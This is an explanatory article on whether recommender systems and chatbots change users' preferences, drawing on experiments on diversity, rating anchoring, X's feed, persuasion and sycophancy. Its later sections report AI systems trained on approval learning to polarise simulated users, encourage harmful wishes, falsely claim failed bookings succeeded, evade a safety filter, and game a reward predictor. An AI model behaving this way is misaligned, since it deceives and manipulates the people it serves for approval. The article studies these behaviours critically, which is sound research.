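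The differences were small, and the agents could choose only between things the person already liked. In the second study, 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents using GPT-5-mini chose the same number for them. The generic agent's choices were more varied than people's own and far more popular, by 2.2 standard deviations. The personalised agent, which worked from a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, chose less popular items than people did. Its choices covered as many categories as theirs but were somewhat more alike in content.

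Agents also picked more popular and less varied items when they chose one at a time instead of all at once, and when they worked from a person's previous choices of, say, films instead of a general description. With most personalised agents, people with unusually varied taste were no more likely than others to receive a varied selection.

The second study also tested whether the order of a list affects people who choose for themselves. Some participants saw the 150 items in random order, and others saw them in an order chosen by a generic or personalised version of ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how varied or distinctive their choices were. It probably matters more in a catalogue of thousands, where people see only the top of the list.

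### Which comparison would settle it

Many of these results are consistent once it is clear what each one compares. People's choices often narrow over time, but this can also happen when they don't follow recommendations. Compared with no recommendations, the older shopping recommenders left the diversity of each person's choices unchanged or raised it, but reduced diversity across all users.

Personalisation has the opposite effect when the alternative is a list of hits. Everyone gets the same hits, which cover several kinds of content because they have to suit many people. A personalised list stays closer to one person's taste but differs from everyone else's. Personalisation therefore narrows each person's choices but makes the population's more varied, as happened with Spotify's podcasts. The generic and personalised agents in the second study by Matz and colleagues differed in the same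 way.

None of these studies shows what years of modern personalisation do to real people. To find out, a service could randomly assign people to personalised recommendations, a list of hits, or search alone, and follow them for at least a year. It would need to train each group's recommender only on that group's data. Otherwise, the system could learn about a user's wider tastes from people in the other groups, and the experiment would miss part of the feedback loop. The groups would also have to be large enough to develop their own hits. The service would need to count kinds of content as well as titles, and report separately on people who stop using it.

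Companies have already run parts of this experiment. Netflix regularly withholds new algorithms from a small share of its subscribers, and by 2019 Spotify was keeping some users out of its home-screen experiments long term. The main obstacle may be that people would watch less without personalisation, as the model by Zielnicki and colleagues predicts.

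## Does recommendation change what people want?

What Mara plays depends on both what she likes and what the service offers her. To show that her preference has changed, researchers therefore have to measure it separately from what the service offers, preferably after the recommendations have stopped.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments on the effect of changing only which videos people are offered. On a site built to look like YouTube, people watched a first video and then chose each later one from a list of four. A "slanted" version offered three videos from the same political side as the last one and one from the other, while a "balanced" version offered two from each side.

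Someone with no political preferences might start with a liberal video and click at random. In the slanted version, the next video would have a 75% chance of being liberal, and the three after that would have chances of 62.5%, 56% and 53%. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced version, so this person's viewing would become 12 percentage points more liberal. Among real participants, the slanted version moved viewing toward their own side by 6 points for liberals and 12 points for conservatives, which is no more than random clicking would produce.

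### An experiment that could show a shift

A good test would begin by playing pairs of unfamiliar songs to Mara and several thousand other people and asking which song they preferred. The songs would cover several styles, and listeners would not see titles, artists or ratings. The service would then randomly assign each person to a recommender that favoured jazz or one that gave every style equal time. After six months, the researchers would switch off both recommenders and give everyone the same unranked catalogue for a few weeks. They would then repeat the test with new songs in the same styles.

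Asking people which of two songs they prefer avoids a problem with ratings, which can be identical for a strict grader and someone who enjoys music less. Using new songs shows whether Mara has come to like jazz or only the recordings she already knows. The researchers would also have to set aside her saved songs and playlists, because through them she would keep hearing what the recommender chose. They would have to follow people who quit the service too, since those who stay may be the ones who liked what they heard.

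Mara might also choose more jazz because she has learned something about it, without any change in her taste. To check, researchers can ask how much she expects to enjoy a song before she hears it. If six months of jazz raised her expectations but not her enjoyment in the blind test, the recommender changed her beliefs. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment on MovieLens that used this idea. The researchers randomly varied which films the site recommended to each person and asked people what they expected of films they had not seen. Recommending a film made people more likely to watch it, beyond the effect of bringing it to their attention, and also changed what they expected of it. People could respond this way even if their tastes were completely fixed.

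### Ratings that move toward the prediction

Many services display a predicted rating next to a film or an album. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this number affects the rating a person then gives. MovieLens users re-rated films they had rated before. When the site showed no prediction, their new ratings were fairly consistent with their earlier ones. When it showed one, their ratings moved toward it, even if the researchers had deliberately made it too high or too low. People could, however, detect that a system was manipulating its predictions.

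Some of these people had probably seen the films long before, so they may have relied on the prediction because their memory had faded. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues largely removed that explanation in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) by having people rate television programmes immediately after watching them. Their ratings still shifted toward the displayed prediction, a form of anchoring. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so they were not just repeating the last number they had seen.

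Adomavicius and colleagues also found that the effect was continuous and linear. To use made-up numbers, if a prediction that is one star too high raises people's ratings by 0.3 stars, one that is two stars too high raises them by 0.6. The researchers saw no sign of a threshold below which exaggerated predictions had no effect.

A follow-up by Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, used "rating drift", a person's rating minus the model's actual prediction, to compare people who had watched different things. Suppose the model predicts that Mara will give an album 3 stars, but the service displays a prediction of 4 and she gives it 3.4. Her drift is 0.4. One person's drift could just mean that the model was wrong. But if people are randomly assigned to see raised or lowered predictions, and those who see raised ones have higher drift on average, the display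 must be the cause.

None of this establishes that people liked the programmes more. In ordinal regression terms, the displayed number could raise Mara's latent score for an album or lower her thresholds, and either could produce the same rating. People may also have had no settled opinion to distort. They may work out how much they liked something only when asked, using whatever evidence is available, and a prediction from a system they trust is reasonable evidence.

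A delay would help separate these explanations. A week later, with no numbers on display, the researchers could have Mara choose repeatedly between the album with the inflated prediction and another she would otherwise like equally. If she chose the first more often than chance, the inflated prediction had affected more than the rating she reported.

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* treats anchoring as an error in the reported ratings and tries to remove it. Correcting the ratings afterwards worked badly, probably because anchoring varies so much between people and items. The researchers were more hopeful about preventing anchoring when people give their ratings.

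Even if anchoring doesn't change anyone's taste, it distorts the ratings a service uses to test and train its model. If Mara would have given an album 4 stars but sees a prediction of 3 and gives it 3.7, the model's error appears to be 0.7 stars instead of 1. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, and the service then trains it on the 3.7 rating.

### Hearing the same music again

Repeated exposure is a more direct way to change taste. In the 1960s, Robert Zajonc showed that people often come to like things just by encountering them more often. In 2004, Karl Szpunar, Glenn Schellenberg and Patricia Pliner tested this with music, playing people some excerpts a couple of times and others up to 32 times. People who concentrated on the music liked it more after a few hearings, but their liking had declined by the 32nd. Among those who heard it in the background while focusing on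 something else, liking kept rising. Schellenberg and other colleagues found the same difference in 2008.

If this holds outside the laboratory, Mara might tire of a song she listens to closely long before she tires of one that plays during dinner. Background listening is common on streaming services, so these services may be able to repeat music many times before listeners get bored. But it is uncertain when liking starts to fall. A 2017 meta-analysis of 81 articles by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rose and then fell with repeated exposure to visual material, but did not find this pattern for sounds.

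These experiments meet part of the standard. The researchers controlled how often people heard each excerpt and measured liking directly instead of inferring it from plays. But people rated the same excerpts they had been hearing, and they did so soon afterwards. The models in which taste drifts toward whatever a service plays require that hearing many jazz recordings, for example, makes people like jazz they have never heard, and that this effect lasts.

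There is little field evidence on whether the effects of recommendation last. Spotify's two-week podcast experiment had no lasting effect on what people streamed, which suggests that it changed what was easy to find rather than what people wanted. The bedtime campaign on the short-video platform had an effect that lasted for weeks, but probably because the recommender had changed what it offered people.

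### Political opinions as a substitute

The largest experiments that measure people's attitudes separately from what they consume are about politics, and political opinions differ from tastes. An opinion about the minimum wage rests partly on beliefs about facts, and people can defend it with reasons and often share it with a party they identify with, whereas they can prefer jazz to folk for no reason. Repeated exposure may therefore change opinions less than tastes, but opinions are more open to arguments and new information, which mostly don't change tastes. The sizes of the effects in these experiments don't apply to tastes, but the experiments still show how to separate people's attitudes from what they are shown, and how influence can outlast a recommender.

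In the first three YouTube-style experiments, people answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage about a week before using the site and again immediately afterwards. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). People watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes in total.

The slanted recommendations had almost no effect on opinions. The two exceptions were in the same minimum-wage experiment, where conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 and moderates whose first video was conservative became more conservative by 0.05. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so a large immediate effect is very unlikely.

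The videos themselves could persuade people. Moderates who received slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative if their first video was conservative than if it was liberal. The recommendations may have had less effect because they changed little of what people saw. A shift of 12 percentage points across four choices is about half a video per person.

A fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, showing people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme throughout or became steadily more extreme. The escalating sequences had no additional effect on opinions. This is decent evidence that one evening of increasingly extreme videos does not radicalise typical viewers, but it cannot show what happens after months of watching. The researchers had trouble recruiting enough people even for sessions this short, and they suggest that smaller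 effects may never be detectable under controlled conditions.

### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer exposure on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could measure both the effect of turning the algorithm on and the effect of turning it off.

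| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points, not significant |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points, not significant |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points, not significant |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points, not significant |

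Turning on the algorithm moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. That is about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 55th. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change. The opinions that moved were about current events and priorities, and people probably hold those less firmly.

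The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. This does not mean that X intended to make anyone conservative, and the experiment was not designed to test whether changing people's views benefited X's system.

#### Whether the effect outlasts the feed

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects, because turning it off did not reverse people's opinions. Their explanation is that turning the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, and those who had it turned off kept following the accounts they already followed.

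This is plausible, but the experiment did not observe it from start to finish, because nobody in the study had the algorithm turned on and then off again. People answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so the first group's changes in opinion may have faded as soon as the study ended. The evidence that effects last comes from the second group, who were already on the algorithmic feed, by choice or by default, before the study began. Their opinions may have stayed the same because earlier effects persisted, or because the algorithm had never influenced them much.

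People who started on the chronological feed were also older, more educated and more interested in news than the other group. After adjusting for such traits, the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off still differed, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain some of that difference.

Even if the new opinions last, it is hard to say why, because the algorithm also affected which accounts people followed. The researchers worked out what people's chronological feeds would contain after seven weeks. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people whose algorithm had been turned on than for people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Turning the algorithm off would therefore not have restored their earlier feeds. They might keep their new opinions because their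 views had really changed, or because they were still reading the same people every day.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether remove this second source of exposure. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Some of Facebook's influence on opinion may therefore depend on people continuing to use it.

Saving an album on a music service is much like following an account. If a recommender leads Mara to save 50 jazz albums, she will keep seeing jazz in her library after the recommender is gone. Her listening could stay changed for years even if her taste doesn't change. That listening could also slowly change her taste, through choices that the service would record as entirely her own.

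### Slow influence and fast persuasion

Small nudges over a long period could in principle have a larger effect than any single experience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a version of this with chatbots. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

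Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Slow influence therefore doesn't necessarily add up to a large effect. But the covert chatbot could argue only when people raised the subject, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. A recommender chooses what people see next every time they open the app. The chatbot was also arguing against what people already believed, whereas recommenders usually give people more of what they already seem to like.

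The effects of a persuasive conversation also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured this by contacting people again in September 2026, after an AI system had tried to change their minds in conversation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when participants were contacted again later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to charity about four and a half months later.

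About a seventh of the AI's original effect remained. If the 21-point shift in the chatbot experiment faded at the same rate, about 3 points would be left, much closer to the 1-point shift from covert argument. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different topics and methods, but it shows why a preference measured on the last day of an experiment can be a poor predictor of what people will want a few months later.

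## Do systems trained on approval learn to influence people?

Even if a system could earn more reward by changing what people want, it may never learn to do so. Researchers test this by training a system with only clicks or approval as its reward and observing its behaviour. Most have used simulated people because letting a system practise manipulation on real people raises ethical problems.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

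In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender to show political articles to five simulated users. They use "user tampering" to mean changing a person's opinions as part of a policy for getting more engagement later. On each of 30 turns, the recommender chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article and earned a point if the user clicked. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. The centrist user started with a 40% chance of clicking a centrist article and a 20% chance of clicking a left-wing or right-wing one.

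The researchers built in one rule for how people change. Each time a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing articles rose, on average, up to a limit of 75%. The same happened in reverse for right-wing users, while the centrist never changed. The rule simplifies a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

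The recommender had no description of this rule, only counts of the articles it had shown from each source and the clicks they had received. It learned by Q-learning, with future clicks counting almost as much as immediate ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple version of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, so that they could tell whether tampering was part of that policy.

With left-wing users, the recommender tested reactions to centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the users clicked more because they had become more partisan. It did the opposite with right-wing users and showed the centrist user mostly articles they already liked. The same three phases appeared with new users who were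 not part of its training.

### How much the simulated users decide

Simple arithmetic shows how much this result depends on the built-in rule. Suppose the system has already identified the strongly left-wing user. Showing only left-wing articles gets an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Opening with one right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click on average but raises the user's chance of clicking on the other 29 turns. The total number of clicks increases if the article raises that chance by more than about 2.6%, because 29 × 0.4 × 0.026 is about 0.3.

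If each opposing article raised the chance by 10%, the best plan would be seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones, for about 18 clicks. If each raised it by 1%, the best plan would include no opposing articles. If opposing articles made people more moderate, showing them would lose the recommender clicks. The simulation therefore can't establish whether tampering would increase clicks from real people. It does show that ordinary training can find such a plan when one exists, and can identify which users it will work on.

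The gain from tampering also seems to have been small. A crude policy that chose at random for ten turns, then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate, earned similar totals. It would have shown partisan users about three opposing articles by chance, so it polarised them a little too. Even so, repeated training runs produced the tampering policy.

Someone could also deliberately build a system to influence people. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) designed rewards for polarising or depolarising simulated users. Sparr presents this as a possible future misuse, and does not claim that anyone is doing it or that current systems could.

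### Chatbots and simulated thumbs

A chatbot has more ways to influence someone than a recommender choosing among three articles. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot toward its highest-rated answers and away from its lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tried.

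| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To report success falsely, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
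| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The therapy and political results are extreme forms of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is wrong or bad for them. Users in those settings already had the wish or the opinion. The advice setting is closer to the worry that systems will change people's preferences, because the users were undecided and the chatbot steered them toward the choice that would make them rate it higher. However, the researchers call the simulated feedback in this setting unrealistic.

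#### Two users in a hundred

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to take drugs, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the rest sound advice.

The chatbot could tell the two groups apart from their background descriptions, so the majority's good judgement did not protect the minority. It behaved differently with the susceptible 2% without losing approval from the other 98%. In the main experiment, the descriptions hinted that the susceptible users were gullible, but the result did not depend on that clue. Paid raters are somewhat safer in this respect, since a model usually has no information about who will grade it.

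#### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in standard safety data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the tests overstated how much safer it had become. The tests also often failed to detect the effects of the harmful training, and showed no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

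The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter was worse at recognising this than the false claims.

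These chatbots looked only one or two steps ahead. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse. They expect longer horizons to matter more as training methods improve.

The experiment's obvious weakness is its lack of real users. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made language models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

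### Training on real people's hearts

Meta has tested a similar method on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users react this way to only about one message in 1,000.

The predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to attract hearts. Han and colleagues then used the predictor as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three chatbots on at least a million prompts each.

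| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes came from a flaw in the predictor. People often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The predictor learned this association, and the most heavily trained chatbot began saying goodbye repeatedly to people who had given no sign of leaving.

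Goodbyes account for little of the 28% gain in hearts, however. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if the unnecessary goodbyes were as popular as natural ones, they would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a change of tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

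The experiment therefore produced two different effects. People really did approve of the cheerful tone, though it made the chatbot less helpful. The goodbyes exploited an error, because they scored well without giving people what the score was supposed to measure. Neither effect required the chatbot to change what anyone wanted. Saying goodbye too early may reduce how much people use a chatbot, so a system planning for long-term engagement would avoid it.

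A predictor that is accurate about ordinary content can become less reliable once a company trains a system to score well on it, because the training can reward outputs that exploit the predictor's mistakes. The 0.95 correlation came from chatbots that were not trained this way.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

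Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had several chances to catch this. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the company released it based on their response. That test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded and was badly suited to finding answers that people like but shouldn't get.

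The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The case shows that a company can make a widely used chatbot more flattering by giving too much weight to immediate approval, and that users' first reactions may not reveal the mistake. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, because several things changed at once.

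The episode also provides very little evidence about lasting changes in users' preferences. The update was fully live for only a few days, and OpenAI's accounts don't include measurements of what users wanted or believed before and after. People who enjoyed the flattery may have liked flattery already.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce praise that pleases people at first and irritates them later. But it could also reward influence that takes longer to work, for the reason given in the argument about horizons.

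### How much of the flattery comes from approval?

Training on approval does not always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. In an idealised version of the training, each possible answer becomes more or less likely in proportion to

original probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is how hard training pushes for reward.

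Suppose Mara tells a chatbot something false, and the untrained model would agree with her 20% of the time. If the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction, training at strength β = 1 raises the chance of agreement to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If corrections score one point higher instead, β = 1 lowers the chance to 8%. Stronger training therefore makes the chatbot more or less sycophantic depending on whether the reward model scores agreement or correction higher. A model that never agreed before training would stay at 0%.

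The researchers tested whether public reward models score agreement above correction, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also generated batches of replies and kept the highest-scoring reply from each. Larger batches made agreement more common on the questions where it had the higher average score and less common on the others.

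The human judgements used to train reward models favour agreement only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three large collections of comparisons between chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

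But averages can hide a problem in individual datasets. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Whom a developer asks, and how, can therefore strongly affect what a reward model learns about flattery.

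Some sycophancy also comes from earlier training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the behaviour was already there after the models learned to imitate text and example answers. Earlier studies conflict on whether it appears even before that, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

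These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, because the three open models learned from fixed sets of compared answers, while OpenAI added a signal from its own users and weakened the signal that opposed flattery. But the findings mean that a chatbot's sycophancy is not, by itself, evidence that training on approval caused it.

#### Approval for harmful conversations

Real users sometimes approve of conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs or lead them to act against their values, such as those in which Claude confirmed a persecution story or wrote someone's romantic messages in full. Distorted beliefs were the most common problem, and the severe form occurred in fewer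 than one in 1,000 conversations.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. A model trained to predict which answers were helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Training a system on either the ratings or the scores could therefore reinforce the problem. Sharma and colleagues note that people may sincerely want to hand over some decisions, although some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it.

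#### When the chatbot knows the user

Giving a chatbot information about a user can make it more agreeable without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user just before the question, which raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Sycophancy brings a chatbot's answer closer to a person's view, but it can also lead to influence, which is a change in the person. Yang and colleagues cite research in which talking to sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. A chatbot that only agrees with Mara could therefore make her more certain of what she already thinks, even if its training never rewarded that effect.

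### Content made to fit a prediction

A chatbot writes each answer, whereas a music service has traditionally picked from existing songs. Services can now generate other kinds of content for one person too. In *TailorMind*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that makes social media posts and videos. They argue that a catalogue can offer people only the nearest existing match to their taste, and that creators take time to notice a new interest. If Mara would love a blend of jazz trio and folk that nobody has recorded, a recommender cannot give it to her.

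TailorMind starts with posts a person has interacted with and adds others that its model predicts they would like. A language model turns these posts into a written profile. The system checks the profile by using it to rank 100 posts, one of which the person had chosen, and rewrites the profile if that post does not come first. It then generates content to match the profile and revises the result.

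#### A larger search finds larger errors

A system that generates content can search far more possibilities, so it has more chances to find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose a song's predicted score is how much Mara would really like it plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring song out of 1,000 would score about 4.6 points above average, but Mara would like it only about 2.3 points more than average. The top-scoring song out of a million would score about 6.9 points above average, and she would like it about 3.4 points more than average. The prediction for the second song is further off, but Mara would still like that song more than the first.

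The result changes if a rare feature causes large prediction errors. Suppose one song in 100,000 has a feature that adds 10 points to its predicted score but nothing to Mara's enjoyment. A catalogue of 1,000 songs has a 1% chance of containing one. A million generated candidates would contain about ten, and one of these would almost certainly score highest. Mara would like it only about 1.1 points more than average, so she would be better off with the small catalogue.

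Training a generator on the predictor's scores reinforces such a feature whenever it appears, as happened with Meta's goodbyes, so the generator doesn't have to find it by luck in one huge batch. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that reward models are especially uncertain about material unlike their training data, which gives systems errors to exploit. Gârbacea argues that averaging conflicting preferences into one score makes the problem worse. A separate model for each person would avoid that averaging, but Gârbacea lists psychological manipulation among the dangers of personalisation.

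#### What the tests measured

Zhou and colleagues tested TailorMind with data from 1,000 users on each of three Chinese platforms: Rednote, Bilibili and Hupu. They measured how closely the generated content resembled each person's history and the next item that person chose. They also used AI models to score its novelty and attractiveness, and web search to check it for invented facts. The profiles also improved the ranking of real posts, by up to 29% on one measure.

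That last result is good evidence that the profiles capture something about people's choices. The similarity scores are weaker evidence that people would like what the system makes, because TailorMind revises its posts to try to raise closely related scores for how well the text matches the pictures and the person's history. A high similarity score may partly reflect those revisions, just as a high predicted number of hearts partly reflected goodbyes. The researchers also studied which generated content people preferred, but none of their tests followed people for weeks to see whether their tastes changed.

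#### Supply without authors

A catalogue is limited to what people have made, usually for reasons unrelated to Mara's predicted score. A service that can generate folk as easily as jazz no longer gains by steering her toward the style it has more of, but it could still gain by steering her toward whatever produces the most engagement.

Generation could also make such a change easier to cause. To lead Mara from jazz to a distant style, a recommender needs existing songs that fall between the two and that she will accept. A generator could make each of those songs as needed and adjust the next one based on how she responded to the last.

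## Which preferences a system should serve, and the designs that follow

Even a service that predicted all of Mara's responses perfectly would have to decide which ones to aim for. If she clicks on a video she would rather not have seen, her impulse conflicts with her considered preference, which is what she would choose on reflection. Her preferences can also conflict over time, as when she comes to love music that now bores her. Services can respond to these conflicts in several ways, each of which gives some of a person's preferences priority over others.

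### When more viewing means less benefit

A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may want more or may wish the host would take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies this problem to online platforms. The company in its model wants to benefit its users but can see only how much they watch.

Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to open the app and wants to watch a limited number of videos. But whenever a video appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Four numbers determine the result:

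- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective side
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective side wants another
- *p* is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive side, which the researchers call "moreishness".

The reflective side wants 1 / (1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After it has had enough, the user watches another p / (1 − p) videos on average and loses W on each. This gives

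benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p).

Suppose a video is worth 1.4 to Mara, the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, and she wants five videos on average.

| Version of the app | Videos watched | Benefit to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| No moreish videos | 5 | 2.0 |
| No moreish videos, but she wants six | 6 | 2.4 |
| Half the videos are moreish | 6 | 1.0 |
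| Two-thirds of the videos are moreish | 7 | 0 |
| More than two-thirds are moreish | 0 | 0 |

If average viewing rises from five videos to six, the company cannot tell whether Mara's benefit has risen to 2.4 or fallen to 1. If it keeps making the videos more moreish, viewing rises until the app is worth nothing to her, and then she suddenly stops using it.

Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more valuable. If *v* rises by the same amount as *p*, Mara's benefit peaks at about 3.5, when she watches about six videos. Her viewing peaks at about 11 videos, when her benefit has fallen back to zero. The amount someone watches can also be a poor measure of benefit when impulse plays no part. For example, someone may have to sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

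Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising viewing works nearly as well as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. We cannot tell from their model how often real services meet these conditions. They also assume that only the reflective side's preferences count. Someone who thinks Mara is entitled to waste an evening might dispute that.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

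*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. Participants rated the two sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

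People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger (by 0.75), and its selection as a whole made people feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So, at least for political content, extra time on the site was a poor sign that people were seeing what they wanted.

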